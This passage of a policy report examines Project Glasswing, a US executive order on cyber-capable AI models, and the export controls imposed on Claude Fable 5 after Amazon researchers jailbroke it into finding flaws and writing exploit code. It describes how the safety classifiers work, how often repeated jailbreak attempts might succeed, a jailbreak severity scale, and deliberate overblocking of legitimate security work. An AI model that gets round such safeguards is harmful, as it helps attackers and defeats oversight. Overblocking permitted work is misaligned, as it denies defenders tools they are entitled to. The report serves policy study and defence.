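Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first group of partners was weighted heavily towards large American companies. These firms already had some of the best security teams in the world, and Anthropic gave them a powerful model for free. Anthropic replies that their software runs almost everywhere, so their repairs protect billions of people. This is a good reason to start with them, but a weaker reason to leave out smaller organisations for long, since often only those organisations can fix the weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic has partly accepted the criticism. Its June expansion added hospitals and utilities, and it said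 then that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

Another criticism is that Glasswing was mainly publicity. Anthropic did stand to make money from it, since participants who used up their free credits would pay for the model. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, wondered at launch whether it was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the entries published this year. Attackers are known to have used only two of these flaws.

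The small number of attacks is weak evidence that the model was harmless. Anthropic reported these flaws privately so that maintainers could fix them before attackers found them, so if the programme works, attackers should exploit very few of them. The 442 entries also omit most of the flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products and fix quietly.

Some of Garrity's other figures make the programme look worse than it is. He counts 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, but most of those findings are candidates that nobody has reported to a maintainer yet. As Cornelißen points out, the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic counts 629 patched flaws because it includes those whose maintainers never replied. Anthropic uses "duplicates" for two of its own findings that are the same flaw, but Garrity took a sharp rise in duplicates as a sign that other people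 were finding the flaws first.

His complaint about a lack of evidence was fairer in April than it is now. Anthropic has published a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each finding that it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can use the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was real or serious, so outsiders still depend on maintainers to confirm that.

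Independent opinion has mostly supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. AISI found that it was the first model to finish its simulated network attack. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote on launch day that the restriction sounded necessary to him (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Garrity accepts that AI is good at finding flaws. His strongest criticism is that the programme has shifted work onto the maintainers it promised to help, and curl's experience supports that criticism.

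### How long the head start may last

In its June announcement, Anthropic estimated that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, the head start would end between December 2026 and June 2027. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading ones, which would end the head start at around the same time. The section on open-weight models covers how quickly rivals caught up.

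Repairs have not kept pace with that timetable. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 532, or a little over three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports that had no known patch in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is smaller, because some of those reports are mistaken and some maintainers have fixed flaws without telling anyone. If only a quarter of the reports needed a repair, the work would still take about 11 months.

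## The US executive order that made cyber capability the threshold

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic widened access to Claude Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic had decided on its own who would get the model first. The order invites developers to make that decision with the government when a model passes a classified threshold based only on hacking ability.

### What Section 3 sets up

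Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a scheme for testing and early access. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security. Defense was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, and Homeland Security through CISA. NIST, the parent of the testing centre that signed the May agreements, has only a consulting role.

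The agencies must develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a covered frontier model. The order doesn't describe the tests or say what the threshold is. If the tests were 100 hacking tasks and the threshold were 60, a model that solved 58 would not be covered, however dangerous it was in other ways.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government also jointly choose "trusted partners," who get the model early so that they can better secure critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

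The order is unclear about who decides whether a particular model meets the threshold. It directs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, in consultation with other officials. Read literally, the order has the director set the threshold and "the Federal Government" decide whether a model meets it. Tech Policy Press and several other commentators interpret the order as also giving the director the final say on individual models.

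Developers don't have to take part. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of CSIS, a Washington think tank, doubted that the order would change much in practice, since five leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's centre test unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

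### What the 30 days cover

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when developers plan to release a model "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Any public release would come later. Many reports nevertheless described the 30 days as a review before public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

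The order sets no length for the partner stage and no minimum for the government stage. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 September and its partners get it on 1 October, the public might get it on 2 October or the following spring. The government stage could also be as short as three days.

The misreading matters because government testers can measure a model and use it to look for flaws, but the partners that make or run the software have to fix it. If public release followed straight after the 30 days, those partners would have no time to use the model before the public could. If the partner stage lasted six months, the 30 days would be a small part of defenders' head start. The order does not specify how long that head start will be.

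Thirty days is less time than software makers usually get to fix a flaw. It is a third of the customary 90-day disclosure deadline and less than half the 63-day average repair time that Landolt and colleagues used. Google and Anthropic are also moving to 30-day deadlines, but theirs start when the software maker receives a report. The order's 30 days start when the government receives the model, before anyone has used it to find flaws, so if testers find one on day 20, the software maker has ten days left to fix it.

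The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that government testers and the developer may also disagree about how serious a problem is or how to fix it. The order doesn't provide for a disagreement that lasts beyond day 30. Since the scheme is voluntary, the developer could presumably release the model anyway.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and with companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for software flaws so that several teams don't scan the same code. It also looks for flaws itself, verifies them, prioritizes repairs, and helps distribute patches.

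These tasks match the problems that Anthropic ran into with Project Glasswing: duplicate findings, slow checking and overloaded maintainers.

During early access, the NSA and the trusted partners could use a new model to find software flaws and send them to the clearinghouse, which would remove duplicates, check and rank the rest, and pass them to the software makers. The makers would then ship patches before the public, including attackers, got the model. Lawfare describes finding and patching flaws in advance as the purpose of early access.

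The order doesn't require the NSA or a trusted partner to report flaws found during early access, and a spying agency may have its own uses for an unrepaired flaw. Jen Roberts predicted that the United States would gain an offensive cyber advantage in *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, written with deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues. The law firm K&L Gates (2026) also treats the two parts as separate, with different deadlines.

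Another clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Glasswing's first round left out small organisations like these. Safa Shahwan Edwards, another expert writing with deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, objected that access to a covered model does not give an organisation the capacity to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon made the same point about Glasswing.

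The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and doesn't direct companies to make them. The administration hadn't specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The second gap is worrying because, as the Congressional Research Service warned, a central collection of unrepaired flaws could become a target for attackers. The Service also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

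Some people also questioned why the Treasury should lead. A technology industry source told Axios that the department's expertise in this area was unclear (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). CSIS thought the choice reflected both the importance of protecting banks and the active role Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had played since April, but noted that much of the government's technical knowledge was in departments with only a consulting role.

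Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Glasswing's experience supports that view. A ranked list helps volunteers choose which reports to handle first, but it doesn't add people to do the repairs. The order's one provision on grants asks officials to look for money for AI that detects flaws, not for people to repair them.

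### From the May draft to the June order

The announcement of Mythos Preview led to the order. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, later suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines.

According to a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the administration had split into three camps. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, wanted as little regulation as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because he feared foreign adversaries would use them as weapons. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wanted developers to voluntarily give the government a first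 look.

Trump planned a ceremony on 21 May to sign a draft close to the Bessent and Wiles position, but called it off hours beforehand. Axios reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken with him since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting (Fortune, 2026). Some of Trump's allies also disagreed with Sacks. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders urged the president to sign the order and wanted more oversight than the draft offered.

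Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, then revived the order. WIRED reported that executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration it could not put off a decision forever, because their models would only get more powerful. Trump approved the new version on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day.

Gizmodo published the shelved draft in full, so anyone can compare the two versions.

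| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Length of the partner stage | Not set | Not set |
| Ability that sets the threshold | Cyber | Cyber |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised |
| Commerce Department's role | Consulted through the NIST director | Consulted through the Secretary, then the NIST director |

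The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found that the only notable differences were the shorter access period and the added role for the Commerce Secretary. Some industry officials had wanted just 14 days of access.

The comparison casts doubt on some accounts of who won what. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credited Sacks for both the shorter period and the voluntary framework. A source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. But the shelved draft was already voluntary and contained that clause, word for word. Sacks may have won those points earlier. The main change between May and June was to cut the government's period by 60 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had "lost the war" despite winning the battle over timing.

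Those 60 days could have been useful. A 90-day period would have matched the customary disclosure deadline, so a software maker that received a report in the first week would have had a fair chance of finishing a patch before the partner stage began. But the industry's complaint was also reasonable. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, so if a developer had waited 90 days, a rival outside the scheme might have released a similar model first.

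### Why cyber, and not biology

According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's aims were to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. The order doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or explain why cyber capability alone sets the threshold. The May draft was also limited to cyber capability, so the last-minute lobbying didn't remove biology.

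Journalists and analysts have offered other explanations. WIRED attributed the order to growing concern inside the administration that attackers could use Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 against critical infrastructure, and CSIS also traced it to Mythos. These accounts explain well why the order covers cyberattacks, but they don't show that anyone considered covering biology and decided against it.

The Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models share human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack. That shift could explain why the order leaves out models that evade human control, which President Biden's 2023 order had included. The shift is a weaker explanation for leaving out biological weapons, which are a security matter.

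The scheme's design suggests another possible reason, though officials have not given it. Early access helps most with hazards that can be patched, such as software flaws, so a biological threshold would have needed a response other than patching. The drafters may also have thought that the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose mandate still includes biological and chemical risks, was already dealing with biological threats.

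A model could be very good at helping a novice grow a dangerous virus and still fall below the order's threshold because it was mediocre at hacking. The Commerce centre could test that model under its own agreements, but the order's provisions for 30 days of access and joint choice of partners would not apply.

Little suggests that the scope has widened since June. Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Congressional Research Service says the memorandum promotes the use of advanced models by national security staff and better protection for data centres. It doesn't appear to add biology to the threshold. Mingyan (Iris) Liu still described the scheme as a classified assessment of cyber capabilities in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo of 9 October. The section on GPT-5.6 covers how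 officials have applied the scheme.

### The argument over a classified threshold

Tech Policy Press acknowledges that classifying the tests keeps adversaries from learning what the government can detect. Publishing the tests, like publishing the Commerce centre's test questions, could also guide attackers and let developers train on them. It would reveal any unpatched flaws the tests used, and a developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

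A measured threshold also has advantages even when it isn't public. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous level of ability a stronger basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order provided.

This disadvantages developers first. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that they may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could help, but the agencies decide what is appropriate. Foreign developers have another problem, because taking part means giving an unreleased model to a US intelligence agency.

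In the memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, Liu objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and judges models against it. Suppose the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100 and the NSA scores a model at 58. The threshold may be too high, or a badly run test may have caused two of the failures, but nobody outside the agencies that designed the tests can tell. A threshold set too low, or a score that is too high, would delay a harmless model. Developers also have less reason to volunteer if they can't see the tests or check that the NSA treats every company alike.

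Liu wants the Defense Department to assign the testing to federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do classified work, and their contracts restrict what they can do for other clients, so they wouldn't depend on money from the companies they assess. A centre would run the classified tests and report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the result is inconclusive. The NSA director would still make the final decision. Federal agencies already buy cloud computing in a similar way. Outside assessors examine each service, and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

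The full memo, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), gives a rough first-year cost of $30 million to $75 million, with an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year. That cost is at least three times the Commerce centre's annual allocation. Liu considered using that centre instead, but thought it had too little money to test so many models in 30 days and was outside the group of national security agencies that the order puts in charge.

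Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The criteria would cover an organisation's role in critical infrastructure, its ability to keep the model secure, its willingness to log how it uses the model, and whether the public benefit matches its commercial advantage. Without such criteria, Liu argues, officials could end up favouring companies they already know. CISA's advisers had told it to clarify how organisations could join an earlier industry partnership, whose first members were mostly large cloud and security companies.

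The research centres would make it easier to catch a badly run test, but they would help less with a badly chosen threshold, because the NSA and the other agencies would still set it. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would also pay the centres for the work, which limits their independence. Liu concedes that they are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement.

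A different proposal in Tech Policy Press would address the secrecy of the threshold more directly. The government would keep its detailed tests classified but publish a simpler threshold for review, based on computing power or ability, as it already does with processor speed in export controls. Developers would then know when to expect a review, and outsiders could debate whether the threshold was set at the right level. Because the public measure would be cruder than the secret tests, it would sometimes flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Officials would also have to keep updating it as models improved.

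## The export-control order against Claude Fable 5

Executive Order 14409 made early government access to powerful AI models voluntary and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. Ten days after President Trump signed it, Commerce used its export-control powers to force two new Anthropic models off the market. It lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on one of the models.

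### One model behind two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5. Anthropic considered the underlying model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it relied on safeguards to make the public version safe.

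The most important safeguards were classifiers that block dangerous-looking requests. In a later description of them, Anthropic lists four kinds of cybersecurity request. Fable 5 should refuse clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware. It should also refuse work that security professionals do every day but that looks just like an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. It should allow everyday tasks such as debugging and installing patches. In between is low-risk work that attackers occasionally find useful, including the search for flaws that other AI models can already find. Anthropic is willing to allow this, but Fable 5 still blocks much of it because the classifiers can't always tell it from something worse. (Separate safeguards cover biology, which a later section discusses.)

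Anthropic calls this deliberate overblocking a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers without reaching anything Anthropic considers dangerous. A universal jailbreak would be much worse, because it would open up a whole class of harmful work and turn Fable 5 into something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody probably would eventually.

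So when someone reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, it mattered how far the jailbreak got past the safeguards and how much it added to what attackers could already do (its marginal risk).

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, two days after the release. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so Amazon may not have acted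 entirely on its own initiative.

The two sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and that it didn't, but they disagree about how much the officials explained. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Fortune (2026) also describes the demand as a choice between a fix and a withdrawal. Amodei argued that the bypass was too narrow to justify either.

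Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

### Why a rule about nationality closed access for everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government doesn't have to publish a rule first. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before sending either model to another country or giving any "foreign person" access to it, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company didn't comply.

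American export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston as well as a company in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An internet address may show which country a user is in, but not their nationality. Many people also reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that an employer's internal tools may automatically pass a foreign employee's request to the model. The only quick way to be sure of complying was to switch off both models for everyone, including Americans.

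The government's power to issue this order is doubtful. Lutnick relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreigner in the world on these grounds.

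It is also unclear whether using an AI model counts as receiving an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model. The Commerce Department's export bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code or technology, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

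The government's best reply may be that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on huge numbers of its answers. Giving users access would then be a little like giving them the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original source code from it. If that possibility isn't enough to trigger the rules, distillation probably isn't either.

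A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### The government's reasoning

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, so the public account comes mostly from anonymous officials. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models on the market as national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level of ability. Officials feared that attackers could gain that level of ability through a jailbreak of Fable 5. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official said they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

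The government may also have had a particular attacker in mind. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. He also said no other department had to approve the letter. The government does not appear to have published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot tell what officials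 thought an attacker would gain.

Even so, the officials' fear was reasonable. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that a model with these abilities was too dangerous for general release, and Amazon had got past the public version's safeguards in two days. On that Friday, nobody could be sure how much further the same method would go. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition.

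Others suspected that the motive was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March, after Anthropic sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection.

### The case that the jailbreak added nothing

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic lists, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration code. An attacker could therefore have obtained these particular results without Fable 5.

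This is strong evidence about the results but weaker evidence about the technique. If the flaws are so simple that every model can find them, finding them doesn't show whether the jailbreak would also have released the stronger model's rarer abilities. Anthropic said that the technique exposed nothing at the level of Mythos. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, similarly said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

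Stamos thought that the White House was alarmed by the model's ability to write a "proof of concept", a demonstration that a flaw is real. Defenders need these to understand what to fix, although attackers can build on them. In his view, only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn them into complete attacks without human help. He organised an open letter arguing that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". More than 40 security leaders had signed by Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

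Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and signed the letter, had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what they found.

Anthropic called the behaviour in the report routine defensive work that fell within its safety margin, but its own later list puts developing exploits (working attacks on a flaw) among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block. The demonstration code looks closer to exploit development than to ordinary bug-finding, which weakens Anthropic's account. The company's statement of 12 June mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and it first mentioned the code on 30 June. Officials therefore had some reason to think a safeguard had failed, even if the failure gave attackers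 nothing new.

Much of the disagreement arose because officials were assessing the power of the model behind the safeguards, while Anthropic and Stamos were assessing what had got past them. A release decision needs both assessments and an estimate of how likely the next jailbreak is to get further. Neither side published such an estimate.

The order also cut off access to Mythos 5, although the jailbreak concerned Fable 5. Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access for at least two weeks.

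### The return of Mythos 5

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to resume giving Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could use it too. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government had approved more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) adds that Lutnick considered the safeguards against "diversion risks" appropriate but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the controls.

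Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The government could choose who used it, and so could rely on those users rather than on the model's refusals. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so preventing misuse depended almost entirely on its safeguards.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Glasswing's foreign partners.

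### A repair to the model

Glasswing tried to reduce the danger by repairing the world's software, whereas the remedy for Fable 5 was to repair the model's safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that recognises the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

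A new classifier is much quicker to install than a software patch, because one update covers every user of Fable 5 and no hospital or utility has to do anything. But it protects much less, because the flaws that Fable 5 found remain exploitable until someone fixes them, and an attacker can look for them with another model. If Anthropic is right that eight other models could do the same work, the new classifier hardly changed the danger to anyone's software.

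The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a new one might succeed more often. Repeated attempts would also raise an attacker's chance of success. If one attempt in a hundred got through and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, which should make repeated attempts easier to spot.

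CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published the tests, as far as the public record shows. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the testing centre that Kessler cited thought well of the safeguards in place when Commerce issued its order. The order may still have had grounds, since strong safeguards can have a vulnerability, but CAISI's view makes the missing evaluation harder to excuse.

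A July test by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, offers some independent support. It compared four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and one other model held, while testers broke those of the other two for under $300 each.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more often. Moussouris had argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. The classifier did block the technique, so she was too pessimistic about whether a fix was possible, but some of the extra false alarms affect the defenders she was worried about.

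### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed four criteria on 30 June and began developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Experts could work significantly faster |
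| Breadth | Works on one narrow target | Works on many kinds of target or attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs specialist knowledge to find | Already public |

Soon afterwards, Anthropic turned the criteria into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

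Capability gain matters most. If it is zero, the assessor stops there and records CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding added nothing to what weaker models could do, so it would get CJS-0 unless reviewers chose to raise it. Anthropic had just lost its main product over that finding, so it had an obvious interest in a scale that would rate it CJS-0. The rule is still sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm.

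A harder problem is the baseline against which a jailbreak is scored. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model discover Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak scores zero. This scoring is accurate for any one finding, but each new model on the market lowers the score of the next jailbreak. Of the eight models that Anthropic used to show that Amazon's finding was harmless, five were its own, two were OpenAI's, and one was Chinese. The FRONTIER Act would use a different baseline, since it doesn't let a developer excuse dangerous help by pointing to another foundation model.

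A scale also can't settle an argument unless both sides accept the same scorer. In August, Gleave complained in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone how quickly to fix them, and don't promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers, so he has unusually good access to these developers.

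By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had taken up the idea from Anthropic and its partners. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum proposed a system that rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. Ferreira compares the proposal to CVSS, which security teams already use to rank software flaws. The proposal remains voluntary and does not require governments to wait for a score before acting.

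### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended. It would give government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards as well as the models. It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order had created. It would provide staff and computing power for joint research. It would also work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

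The first commitment goes further than the executive order, which provides only for tests of hacking ability. But earlier testing would not necessarily have prevented the dispute. By Anthropic's account, the US government had already helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object. The government and Anthropic had no agreement on which later discovery would justify withdrawing the model. None of the four commitments specifies such a discovery, or how long the government would have a model before release.

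Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Its October draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model, which would rule out a repeat of the letter sent on a Friday evening in June.

Commerce has kept the option open. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the executive order's officially voluntary path. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Commerce acted before the executive order's testing process could have begun. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and an administration official said any model at Mythos's level or above would have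 to go through the government before release.

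## GPT-5.6 and the US list of trusted partners

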